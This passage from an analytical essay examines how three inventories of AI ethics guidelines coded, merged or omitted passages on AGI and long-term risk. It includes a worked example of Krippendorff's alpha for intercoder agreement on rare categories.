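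Like AGI, democratic control of AI systems has no row in Hagendorff's table. He wrote that only the Montréal Declaration and AI Now's 2019 report explicitly address it, but hidden costs has a row with the same number of documents. The political abuse of AI has no row either, although he considered it neglected without good reason. His choice of rows did not strictly follow frequency or importance.

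### Where the passages dropped out

It is possible to follow the six documents with known passages on AGI or superintelligence through each inventory and see where they disappeared.

| Documents remaining | Jobin and colleagues | Fjeld and colleagues | Hagendorff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any selection | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| After the choice of documents and versions | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| After the choice of pages | 3, if the team coded only the parts it named | 2 | 6 |
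| After the threshold | 3 | 2 | 5 or 6 |
| With a row for the subject | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Harvard inventory left out the OpenAI Charter and IEEE's chapter because of its choice of documents and versions, so its readers could not learn that a company trying to build AGI had made commitments about long-term risk. Jobin and colleagues left out only the Beijing principles for this reason.

Hagendorff kept all six, partly because he used the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018). The final version had been out for almost six months when he submitted the article, and it would have been a much weaker candidate under the paragraph rule.

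The choice of documents did far more damage to the other subject, machines as moral agents, because Hagendorff excluded robotics guidelines.

The choice of which pages to code excluded the White House and EU passages from the Harvard inventory, and may have excluded them from the ETH Zurich inventory too. The issuers expressed the most doubt in these two passages. In the EU draft, AI HLEG placed a notice above the passage saying that the subject had been "highly controversial" among its members.

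Issuers tend to leave unsettled subjects out of their principles, so coding only the principles disproportionately excludes passages that express doubt or disagreement. The passages that remain in the Harvard inventory, from Asilomar and Beijing, give the impression that everyone who considered advanced AI wanted people to prepare for it.

The ETH Zurich inventory sorted content by ethical principle, and that choice alone would have been enough to hide how often long-term risk came up. A list of harms could have included it, as the later AI Risk Repository did. Hagendorff's table did not have this limitation because it already mixed values such as fairness with topics such as the future of employment and the AI arms race.

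The Harvard team used one broad code for long-term effects, which hid who had written about AGI and whether they agreed. Merging codes in the ETH Zurich inventory hid the disagreement over whether machines can be responsible.

The threshold for counting a document affected the counts least. Hagendorff's threshold could have excluded only the EU draft and, on a loose reading, the First Edition. The other two teams counted any document with at least one relevant passage.

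None of these choices explains why Hagendorff had no row for AGI. He believed that the guidelines did not discuss it, so the row would have been empty. The most likely cause is therefore a mistake in reading the guidelines, which would have been easier to correct than any of the coding choices.

### Would two coders have agreed?

Researchers usually test a content-analysis coding scheme by having two people apply it separately and comparing their results. The percentage of agreement can be misleading when the subject is rare.

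Two coders read the same 84 documents, and each marks five as discussing AGI. Three documents are on both lists. Each coder also marks two that the other doesn't, so they differ on four documents and agree on 80 of 84, or 95%. The rate is this high because nearly all of those 80 documents obviously don't mention AGI.

The methodologist Klaus Krippendorff devised a measure that allows for this, called alpha:

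α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the share of documents on which the coders disagree, and *D*ₑ is the share on which they would disagree if they assigned the same labels at random. Alpha is 1 when the coders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Here *D*ₒ is 4/84, or 4.8%. The coders used the "AGI" label so rarely that *D*ₑ is only 11.3%, which makes alpha 0.58. Krippendorff advised relying on data only when alpha is at least 0.8, and drawing only tentative conclusions when it is between 0.667 and 0.8.

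Now suppose each coder marks 42 documents as discussing privacy, and they again differ on four. *D*ₒ is the same, but *D*ₑ rises to 50.3% and alpha to 0.91. The count for privacy is therefore reliable, even though the same number of disagreements made the count for AGI unreliable.

Jobin and colleagues did not report agreement between their coders, and Hagendorff had no second coder. Even a high overall agreement score would have mostly reflected agreement on the common categories. The recount above has the same weakness. Its two doubtful cases under the paragraph rule could raise the total for AGI by 40%, from five to seven. Two extra documents would raise Hagendorff's figure for privacy by only 11%, from 18 to 20.

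Another argument for merging narrow codes into a broad category is that the count then depends less on who did the coding. Two careful people may choose different narrow codes for the engineers' invented sentence, but they are more likely to agree that it concerns preventing harm. The drawback is that the broad category records less detail.

### The case for the inventories

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena were looking for agreement, so rare subjects mattered little to them. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* describes the search for consensus as a common focus of such scholarship, along with neglected issues and how companies define their responsibilities. It is unfair to judge their study as a survey of unusual concerns.

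A risk is also different from a principle. A duty to avoid harm already covers extinction caused by AI, so a separate principle would add only emphasis. Similarly, a code of medical ethics can tell doctors to do no harm without a separate principle for each disease they might spread.

Some issuers drew this distinction themselves. In the EU draft, AI HLEG listed five principles, most of them from medical ethics, and discussed AGI in a separate section as a possible concern. A team that placed AGI outside the principles was therefore following the draft's structure. The draft's footnotes cite an analysis of six earlier sets of principles, including Asilomar's, so the experts had drawn on a merged list before any inventory coded their text.

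Advanced AI was also a small part of most of the documents that covered it. It took up about 2% of the White House report, 5% of the pages in the first IEEE draft, and 19% of the text of the Asilomar principles, where it is the subject of the last five. Only the OpenAI Charter has AGI as its main subject. A team reading 84 documents could easily treat short passages on advanced AI as background.

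Other subjects were also merged into broader categories. Fjeld and colleagues put the environment under accountability, and nobody would infer that they wanted to hide climate change. Every table of this kind has to merge some subjects to be shorter than the guidelines it summarizes.

These arguments justify the ETH Zurich and Harvard tables as answers to the questions those teams asked. They are weaker for Hagendorff, whose stated aims included pointing out omissions and who therefore needed to be right about what the guidelines omitted. They also don't explain why none of the teams added a short list of the rare subjects it had found and merged. Such a list would have left every published count unchanged and shown readers that a missing row did not mean nobody had written on the subject.

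### What a count of guidelines can measure

A more basic objection is that counts make agreement look greater than it is. Héder compares AI guidelines with the first American boiler code, which engineers devised in 1884 and which became law in 1907. The code set limits on steam pressure in pounds per square inch, so anybody could check whether two codes agreed. As technology became more complex and changed faster, regulators moved towards abstract guidance that developers had to interpret. Two companies can endorse "fairness" without agreeing on anything an inspector could check, yet an inventory records them as agreeing.

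Héder also found that it is often unclear whom a guideline addresses. Nearly all of them say to avoid bias, but the instruction may be for developers, the AI, or both, and sometimes it is impossible to tell. Coders can put all of these under fairness, which is tied for first in Hagendorff's table, at 18 documents. That category does not distinguish guidelines that treat the machine as the one following the rule from guidelines that treat it as a product. Some of the evidence about artificial moral agents may therefore be counted under fairness, where a separate row for moral agency would not have caught it.

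Counting also gives every document equal weight, so Microsoft's 75 words add as much to a total as an OECD recommendation. Héder instead chose seven guidelines for their likely influence, while admitting that judging influence is "an inexact science". They come from the OECD, IEEE, the EU, Beijing, Google, Microsoft and the White House. At least three of the seven (43%) mention AGI, although the EU's final text does so only in a footnote. The same rule gives at least 27% in Hagendorff's sample and at least 6% in the ETH Zurich collection. Seven documents are too few for a precise estimate, but the choice of sample evidently matters as much as the choice of rule.

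Each of these coding choices has an ordinary explanation in the team's question, its method or a mistake, and none is evidence that anyone meant to suppress the subject. What the researchers wrote also suggests that they weren't trying to hide it. Fjeld and colleagues raised existential risk in their discussion of the long-term code, although their sources for it were thin. In the conclusion of the published article, Hagendorff put the danger of a malevolent AGI first in his list of omissions.
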